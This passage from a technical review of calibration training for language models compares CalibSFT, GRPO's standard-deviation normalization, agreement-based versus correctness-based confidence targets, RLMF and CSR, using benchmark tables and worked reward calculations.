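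Wang and colleagues' filter worsens the problem for RLCR, DCPO and CoCA. Low confidence earns the most reward on questions that the model always gets wrong, and the filter discards the groups of answers to those questions. This may explain part of the overconfidence on hard benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues used the same filter in their runs with and without the remedy.

### CalibSFT

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

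1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a mixed target: half the question's success rate plus half the response's own outcome.
2. The target replaces the confidence that the model stated. The reasoning and the answer stay the same.
3. The training set takes an equal number of responses for each target value, so that the many targets of exactly 0 or 1 don't dominate.
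4. Right responses train the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Wrong responses train only the confidence, so that the model learns to doubt its errors without learning to repeat them.

The method averages the loss separately over the reasoning and answer tokens and over the confidence tokens, then weights the two averages equally. Otherwise the few confidence tokens would have little effect on the loss, because the reasoning is so much longer. When training used every token of both right and wrong responses, AUROC was 0.77 with this weighting and 0.62 without it. Training on the confidence tokens alone reduced accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 58.5% for the full method.

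They tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement-learning methods on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, most of them factual or reading-comprehension questions. C3RL, the last method in the table, uses whole-number confidences from 0 to 9. Each cell gives the average without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
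| RLCR | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.17 |

Both measures improved on average for every method, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues repeated runs only for RLCR and DCPO, and for these the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Over three seeds, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics was 0.821 without CalibSFT and 0.863 with it, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.002. The other three methods have one run each. On individual benchmarks, ECE fell in 61 of 80 comparisons.

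Outside mathematics, the models remain poorly calibrated. With CalibSFT, the five methods have average Brier scores of 0.22 to 0.24 there, worse than the score of about 0.21 that a model with the same accuracy would get by stating its average accuracy on each benchmark for every answer. On mathematics, RLCR with CalibSFT scores 0.13, better than the 0.19 from stating the average accuracy.

The models also used far more of the scale. Without CalibSFT, RLCR's three most common values covered 68% of its mathematics responses, and with it they covered 21%. The effective number of values rose from 7 to 49. (This is the exponential of the entropy of the stated values, so it counts rare values very little.)

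A wider confidence scale matters because a threshold can only separate answers with different confidences. Wang and colleagues tested a system that sends low-confidence questions to a stronger model, under a limit on how much accuracy the system may lose. With DCPO alone, it sent 82.9% of questions to the stronger model whether the limit was 1% or 2%. With CalibSFT, it sent 77.4% at the 1% limit and 33.3% at the 2% limit.

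Sampling uses most of the compute. Generating 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for a 200-step RLCR run, while fine-tuning took 9. Generating ten responses per question would take about 32 GPU-hours.

### Does the wider scale explain the gain?

CalibSFT both gives the model a wider range of confidence values and teaches it which values fit which answers. It raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.80 before any reinforcement learning, so part of the final gain may come from that teaching.

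The balancing ablation comes closest to separating the two. It compares fine-tuning on the balanced set with fine-tuning on the raw set, where most targets are 0 or 1.

| Fine-tuning set | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Share of top three values | Effective number of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 | 47% | 29.9 |
| Unbalanced | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.817 | 92% | 3.3 |

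The unbalanced model states confidence over a much narrower range, but has better AUROC and Brier scores. Wang and colleagues argue that the balanced model's wider range helps during reinforcement learning, but they report this comparison only from before that stage. Training both models with the same reward would test their explanation directly.

They also varied how the model states its confidence. With CalibSFT, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics rose by about the same amount in every format:

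| Format | Available values | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 3 | 0.736 | 0.796 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.818 | 0.863 |

A model can rank its answers better without dozens of confidence values. Even with only three labels, its confidence can still bunch if it writes "high" every time, so these results are consistent with the idea that models need more training in using low values. Finer steps did improve calibration. The expected calibration error was 0.086 with steps of 0.01 and 0.121 with steps of 0.05.

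The ablation of λ, the weight on the success rate, also supports the equal mixture, but less clearly outside mathematics. There, λ = 0.5 had the highest AUROC after fine-tuning (0.678), but λ = 0.75 had the lowest Brier score (0.284, compared with 0.308 for λ = 0.5). Using only outcomes or only success rates reduced AUROC to below 0.60.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Gradient suppression keeps a model near the confidence values it started with. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can instead push a model to the ends of the scale. Bereket and Leskovec saw this in their forecasting experiments and attribute it to rewards that vary more after one outcome than after the other.

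Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's predictions cluster closely around 0.7. Under squared error, a small change in the prediction changes the reward 2.3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore 2.3 times as large when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it reduces the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for a confident success.

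Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the distorted target for large groups and any number of outcomes. If outcome k has probability q(k), and the rewards have standard deviation σₖ when k happens, training aims for probabilities proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is GRPO's small constant. With two outcomes, predictions clustered around m and a negligible ε, this has a simple form: the odds of the distorted target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of m. For a true probability of 0.7 and predictions around 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the predictions reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and then 0.97. The same holds for any smooth proper scoring rule, because the slopes of its two rewards always have the ratio (1 − m) to m.

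This agrees with Bereket and Leskovec's calculations. The division caused little bias when predictions were spread evenly over the scale. The bias appeared once predictions gathered around the true probability, and it grew as predictions became more extreme. In their simulation, AUROC was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was the same. They also ruled out GRPO's clipping as the cause, because changing the clipping threshold made almost no difference.

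With more than two outcomes, the distortion doesn't always cause overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards vary twice as much when the first happens as when either of the others does. The distorted target is then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search for evidence and forecast real events. In their ablations, the division worsened the forecasts' scores under proper scoring rules but left how often the top-ranked outcome was correct largely unchanged, as in the simulation.

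When a model states confidence in its own answers, the effect should be strongest in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This might explain why, in a plot in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B's confidence values on five mathematics benchmarks gather at the extremes after RLCR but are spread more evenly after DCPO. The plot's vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes rarely stated values look more common than they are.

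Wang and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the same model with both methods. DCPO's most common value covered 59% of mathematics responses, compared with 33% for RLCR, and its effective number of values was 4.4, compared with 6.9. Their filter removes the groups in which the division does the most damage. If the original experiments kept those groups, that could explain the difference in RLCR's results, but neither paper tests this.

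### Runs stuck near 0.1

A model's stated confidence can also settle at a low value. Tan and colleagues describe training runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Average confidence moved to about 0.1 partway through training and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving.

In one response from the end of such a run, the model correctly named the company that produced an episode of *The Grand Tour*. It explained that the answer came directly from one of the sources, then stated a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mistook the scale for one from 0 to 10, where 10 would mean certainty.

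One suggested explanation is that the reward reinforced the mistake. Under the Brier reward, stating 0.1 has a higher expected reward than stating 0.9 whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5, as it was for many questions in this dataset. Once nearly every response stated 10, the model would have had few other values to learn from.

However, the same thing happened with the correctness-only reward, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. In that case, the model may have drifted to 10 by chance, since training reinforces every token in a successful response, including the confidence. Tan and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have been the cause. The problem mostly did not recur when they restarted the runs from the same fine-tuned model, and they used the new runs in their main results.

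### What to monitor

ECE alone can hide this bunching. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark where Qwen3-8B gets more than 80% of questions right, Wang and colleagues' DCPO model had an ECE of only 0.023 because its confidence clustered around its accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.59. With CalibSFT, ECE worsened to 0.136 while AUROC improved to 0.76.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast on 842 questions. Stated confidence, after calibration, had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 compared with 0.070), but only half the resolution (the part of the Brier score that rewards telling easy cases from hard ones). Stated confidence therefore had a worse Brier score (0.171 compared with 0.147).

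Three measures catch most of these failures when tracked together with ECE:

- **Distinct confidence values per question.** In Wang and colleagues' runs without CalibSFT, groups of eight responses contained fewer than 5.3 on average. If most groups contain only one value early in training, the model has little to learn from.
- **Entropy of the confidence tokens.** This measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible numbers. It closely tracked the number of distinct values, and CalibSFT more than tripled it. Because it uses the model's probabilities, it can show that other values are still possible even when a small group happens to contain only one.
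- **AUROC.** If ECE falls while AUROC stays flat, the model is probably only adjusting its average confidence. A fixed set of held-out questions is safer for this than the training groups, because a filter can remove the easiest and hardest questions.

A well-trained model may state few distinct confidence values per question. If it can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones, it should state the same confidence each time it answers. It should still state different values for easy and hard questions, so the spread across questions needs its own check. Ghosh and colleagues required at least three distinct values for each combination of model and dataset. Their 7-billion-parameter base model failed this requirement on all six datasets when it had to choose among five verbal labels, because it used almost only the most and least confident ones.

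Average confidence would show that a run was stuck near 0.1, but not why. To find the cause, Tan and colleagues recommend checking whether the model's written assessment of its answer agrees with the confidence it states.

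## Whether agreement with one's own samples amounts to calibration

A stated confidence of 0.9 can mean that the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten, or that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Targets based on agreement among the model's own samples train the first meaning, and targets based on correctness train the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first aim faithful calibration and the second factual calibration.

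The two targets differ most when a model has a firm misconception. For 20 samples of one question, they might be:

| The 20 samples | Agreement target | Success-rate target |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Ten give the right answer, the other ten all differ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All give the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, an agreement target teaches full confidence and a correctness target teaches none.

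The difference is usually smaller on new questions, because the model can't identify which of its consistent answers are wrong. If it gives the same answer in every sample on a set of questions, and 80% of those answers are right but it can't distinguish them from the rest, a correctness target with a proper reward teaches it to state 0.8 on all of them, while an agreement target teaches it to state 1.

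The main argument for agreement is that measuring it requires no answer key. Agreement also reflects how consistently the model answers each question. A model that always states its average accuracy is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't show that it answers some questions identically every time and others almost at random. The argument for correctness is that a consistent error does as much harm as an inconsistent one to someone who acts on it.

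### Agreement ranks answers well but overstates accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on two kinds. One was the raw share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the other was their usual label, which converts that share into measured accuracy. On held-out questions of the same types, ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 with raw labels and 0.04 to 0.08 with converted ones. AUROC was about the same, at 0.65 to 0.87 with raw labels and 0.67 to 0.86 with converted ones.

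So agreement carried nearly all the information needed to rank the answers, but it was too high as an estimate of accuracy. The model learned both the ranking and the overconfidence. Ni and colleagues likewise found that agreement among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's samples correlates strongly with the model's success rate on TriviaQA but is generally higher than that rate.

Steyvers and colleagues also added a little random noise to their labels, since ten samples can give only 11 levels of agreement. On TriviaQA, the model trained with noise used 81 different confidence values, compared with 12 for the model trained without it. ECE and AUROC hardly changed, so the extra values added almost no information.

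### Fitting a curve from entropy to error

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, convert disagreement into a probability of error before reinforcement learning begins.

1. The base model answers each question several times, and they compute the von Neumann entropy s of the answers' text embeddings.
2. On held-out questions with known answers, they fit a curve that predicts whether the model's answer is wrong:

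u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B)))

3. The fitted value u becomes the target for the model's stated uncertainty.

This is Platt scaling. The fit chooses A and B to give the best average logarithmic score. If it gave A = 10 and B = −1.5, for example, the targets for 20 samples that differ only in their answers would be:

| Samples | Entropy divided by log 20 | Fitted probability of error |
|---|---|---|
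| All agree | 0 | 0.18 |
| Evenly split over two answers | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Evenly split over four answers | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| All differ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve gives the numbers a meaning that raw entropy lacks. It also makes the original scale irrelevant, because A and B adjust for any stretching or shifting. Omitting the division by log 20 would change A but not the targets, and reversing the sign would only make A negative.

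The fitted curve preserves the order of the questions, so it ranks them exactly as well as the entropy did. A unanimous wrong answer gets an uncertainty of 0.18, the same as a unanimous right one. Fitting the curve also requires correctness labels, although only enough to estimate two numbers. Jenane and colleagues get these labels by having GPT-4o mini compare a low-temperature answer with the reference answer.

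They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The answers were written in advance, and the reward applied only to the statement of uncertainty that followed. The reward was one minus the absolute error, with errors below 0.05 counted as 0.05. Their comparison run used a Brier reward whose target was the correctness of the single answer.

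| Method | ECE | AUROC | Rank correlation with fitted target | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.322 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reflects first | 0.342 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward, hard target | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Fitted entropy target | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

The first three columns of figures are for 2,000 held-out questions from the training datasets. The entropy target gives a much lower ECE on these questions and on GSM8K, which was not used in training. The Brier run has a slightly higher AUROC on both. The rank correlation favours the entropy method by design, because it measures agreement with that method's own target.

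The choice of target may not explain the whole difference in ECE. The two rewards also use different measures of error, and GRPO may have put the Brier run at a disadvantage. All 16 statements in a group concern the same answer, so under the Brier reward they share one 0-or-1 outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation in this situation pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using group-normalized rewards, which suggests they kept the division. A soft target shared by the group avoids the problem. However, Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a similar ECE of 0.130 from the same model with PPO, so the division is unlikely to be the only cause.

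The GSM8K result is striking but hard to interpret. Both trained models rank answers equally well on GSM8K, so the entropy method's advantage comes entirely from the level of its confidence. A curve fitted to other questions sets that level, and the same entropy may not imply the same error rate in arithmetic. Without the model's accuracy on GSM8K, we can't tell whether its stated confidence is better than a constant value. The results also come from only one model.

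### Training on agreement first and adding a few labels

Ni and colleagues also use agreement and a small number of labels, but they retrain the predictor on the labels instead of fitting a curve. Their method, EliCal, trains a linear layer on top of the model and small adapter weights inside it to output a confidence before the model answers.

1. In the first stage, the target is the share of 20 samples that agree with the greedy answer. This uses about 568,000 questions and no answer key.
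2. In the second stage, training continues on a small labelled set, with the success rate of the 20 samples as the target.

Both stages of EliCal minimize squared error. With 1,000 labelled questions, about 0.18% of the total, EliCal reached roughly 98% of the performance of training with labels for every question. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, it also outperformed a predictor trained only on the labels.

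They explain that labels are normally used first to teach the model to express a confidence at all and then to correct its level. Agreement can do the first without labels. The second stage is also more flexible than Platt scaling, because it can change which questions get higher confidence than others. If unanimous answers about film directors are often wrong and unanimous answers about capital cities rarely are, Platt scaling has to give both the same confidence, but a retrained predictor can give them different ones.

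EliCal reduces the number of reference answers needed but not the computation, because each labelled question still needs 20 sampled answers to be marked. It reads confidence from the added layer, so its results don't show that a model could learn to write its confidence as a number with as few labels.

### Transfer to new subjects and new tasks

Steyvers and colleagues trained on three datasets at once (MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA), with agreement converted to accuracy, then tested GPT-4.1-mini on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (clinical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

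| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The ranking improved on all three, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. On the training datasets, ECE after the same training was 0.04 to 0.08. One would expect this if the model's estimate of its own stability carries over to new subjects better than the conversion from stability to accuracy.

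They also tested transfer to another way of expressing confidence, in which the model is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on single confidence numbers did not improve these choices, and training on choices did not improve the numbers. If both relied on the same internal estimate of certainty, training either should have improved the other.

Training on both tasks together improved the numbers more than training on numbers alone. On the three new datasets, AUROC rose by a further 0.03 and ECE fell by a further 0.04. Llama 3.1 70B gained similarly, but its choices between questions were slightly worse than after training on choices alone.

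The choice task also separates stability from correctness, because it trains the model to pick whichever question has the higher agreement. Within the training datasets, the probability of picking that question rose by 0.12. When the model answers only one of the two questions correctly, the probability of picking the one it gets right rose by 0.05. On GSM8K, the first probability rose from 0.61 to 0.75 while the second went from 0.75 to 0.74, so the model learned to predict its own consistency but got no better at predicting its errors.

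### Rewarding faithfulness alongside correctness

Liu and colleagues reward both aims at once, with most of the weight on agreement. Their model writes a confidence c after each sentence. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each of the other sampled responses is consistent with that sentence, and the average result is the agreement g. The reward adds up:

- 12 × (1 − (c − g)²), averaged over sentences, for faithfulness
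- 1 − (average c − correctness)², for calibration against correctness
- 1 for a correct response
- rewards for keeping to the output format

For a one-sentence answer with probability p of being right, this reward is highest when the stated confidence is (12g + p)/13. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, g is 1 and p is 0, so the confidence that earns the most reward is 0.92. The correctness terms therefore do little to stop a model from being confident in an error it makes consistently.

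The method, called RLMF, adds a second step in which the model, after writing a response, predicts what share of its confidences were within 0.10 of the sampled agreement. For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by a factor between 1 and 2 that increases with the accuracy of this prediction. The aim is to reinforce responses where the model reports its stability well and also predicts accurately how well it did so.

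They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from PopQA, which covers mostly obscure people and works, and tested the models on ten datasets. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between expressed confidence and agreement, weighted so that every level of agreement counts equally. The last column compares agreement, not stated confidence, with correctness.

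| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same rewards, no second step | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same rewards, no second step | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The untrained models expressed confidence with hedging words, while the trained ones wrote numbers. When Liu and colleagues had another model convert the numbers into hedging words, faithfulness was almost the same, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen.

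They report gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but the 63% comes from Qwen3-8B alone, where the model trained the ordinary way scored below the untrained one. They note that ordinary training often produced malformed text. On each of the other three models, the second step added 0.07.

The faithfulness score also has a higher baseline than the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues give for a constant confidence. Their figure holds only for a constant of 0 or 1. If agreement is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model always states 0.5, the average gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Their breakdown by level of agreement shows that the trained Llama does better than this constant at the extremes, where it matters. On PopQA, even without the second step, it scored 0.71 when agreement was below 0.1 and 0.90 when it was above 0.9, whereas always stating 0.5 would score about 0.55 in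 both ranges.

The claim that training on one dataset generalizes to ten needs qualifying, because before reinforcement learning each model had supervised training on 200 questions from each of the ten test datasets, with measured agreement as the confidence label. Without this supervised training, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness after RLMF averaged 0.69 instead of 0.83.

The table also shows that a faithful model isn't necessarily well calibrated. After RLMF, a Llama model that reported its agreement with its own samples perfectly would have a Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by stating its average accuracy of 41% for every answer.

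### Frozen targets and moving targets

An agreement target computed before training becomes outdated if training changes the model's answers. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA for correctness alone, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 31%. Success rates measured before training would therefore have been 12 points too low on average. Targets can also end up too high, as in Cacioli's fine-tuning, where accuracy fell by more than seven points after the targets had been set.

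Jenane and colleagues largely avoid this. Their training changes only a small set of adapter weights, which a user can switch off while the model answers and switch on when it states its uncertainty. The base model gives the answers, so its measured entropy still applies. As with Rewarding Doubt, however, the answers can't improve. Shi and colleagues also freeze their targets and train only the uncertainty statement, but if the model answers with the updated weights, its answers may agree with each other less often than they did before training.

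Recomputing the target from each training group keeps it current, but it also lets the model reduce the error by changing its answers to match its stated confidence, rather than only by adjusting the confidence. If every response gives the same answer and states a confidence of 1, the faithfulness error is zero even if the answer is wrong.

RLMF's reward can push in that direction because it updates the answers too. Suppose six of ten one-sentence responses give A, four give B, B is right, and every response states 0.9. Ignoring the format rewards and the second step, the rewards are:

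| Answer | Agreement | Faithfulness | Calibration against correctness | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 10.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 11.11 |
| B (right) | 0.4 | 9.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 10.99 |

The wrong answer gets more reward because it is more common. The incentive to give it disappears once the model has learned to state 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, when the totals become 12.64 and 13.64. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, while the model is overconfident. After RLMF, accuracy was higher than before training in three of the four models and one point lower in Qwen3-4B, so the models did not widely settle on common wrong answers. With the same rewards but no second step, however, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% in Qwen3-4B and from 49% to 37% in Qwen3-1.7B. The incentive may have contributed to those losses, but so may the malformed text.

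*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies training that rewards each response for giving the group's most common answer, with no answer key and no stated confidence. If the most common answer has probability q, a full optimization step multiplies its odds, q/(1 − q), by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1 and q = 0.6, q rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three steps. Real updates are smaller than a full step, but q still approaches 1 as long as the same answer remains the most common, whether or not it is right.

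They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the answer key, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Within 600 steps, this collapse occurred when they trained on 512 or more problems but not when they trained on 128 or fewer.

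Success rate is a safer target than agreement when the target is recomputed during training. DCPO computes success rates from the current group of responses, so if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the target falls to 0, whereas an agreement target would rise to 1. DCPO also applies its confidence reward only to the confidence tokens, so the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to change its answers. However, DCPO needs an answer key for every question.

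### Making agreement track correctness

Yu and colleagues' method, CSR (calibration with semantic reward), deliberately changes the model's answers so that right ones agree and wrong ones differ from each other. The model doesn't state a confidence. Instead, after training, the researchers sample 16 answers and compute the confidence as exp(−H), where H is the semantic entropy. This is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

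In training, each response belongs to a group of eight. If a share a of the other seven agree with it, it earns

- 1 + λa if it is right
- λ(1 − a) if it is wrong

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 over the course of training. A group might contain different numbers of right answers, all of which agree with one another:

| Response | Reward at λ = 0.8 | Reward at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the only right one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
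| Right, one of two | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Right, one of four | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| Wrong, and shared with three others | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, and shared with no other | 0.80 | 1.20 |

A wrong answer that several responses share always gets a lower reward than one that only a single response gives, so the reward discourages the model from repeating the same mistake. But late in training, on hard questions where only one or two responses are right, the right answer also gets a lower reward than a wrong answer that only one response gives.

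This may partly explain why CSR improves accuracy less than correctness-only training does. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose to 27% with CSR and to 31% with correctness alone. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples. AUROC fluctuated between 0.84 and 0.99 in that run, but there were almost no correct answers left to rank.

They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets. The averages are:

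| Method | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, agreement | 0.173 | 0.75 | 0.259 | 0.79 | 0.201 | 0.74 |
| Correctness only, agreement | 0.186 | 0.77 | 0.258 | 0.78 | 0.206 | 0.75 |
| Rewarding Doubt, stated | 0.197 | 0.78 | 0.122 | 0.76 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.163 | 0.70 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 0.184 | 0.68 |
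| CSR, agreement | 0.108 | 0.83 | 0.111 | 0.87 | 0.130 | 0.80 |

The comparison with the first two rows is sound because all three methods use the same kind of score. It shows that correctness-only training barely changes how well agreement predicts correctness, while CSR improves it a lot. The gains also held in 23 of 24 comparisons when Yu and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with four other ways of scoring the same samples.

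The AUROC comparison with stated confidence is less fair. For the agreement methods, a question counts as right if at least half of its 16 answers are right. Those right answers agree with one another, so a question that counts as right can't have very low agreement. Rewarding Doubt and RLCR don't have this advantage, because their scores come from a single greedy answer.

CSR needs an answer key for training, which agreement targets were meant to avoid, and repeated sampling afterwards, which stated confidence was meant to avoid. However, sampling eight answers instead of 16 barely lowers its AUROC on HotpotQA. A model trained with CSR could be a better starting point for an agreement target, since the answers it repeats across samples would more often be right, but Yu and colleagues do not train it to state its confidence.
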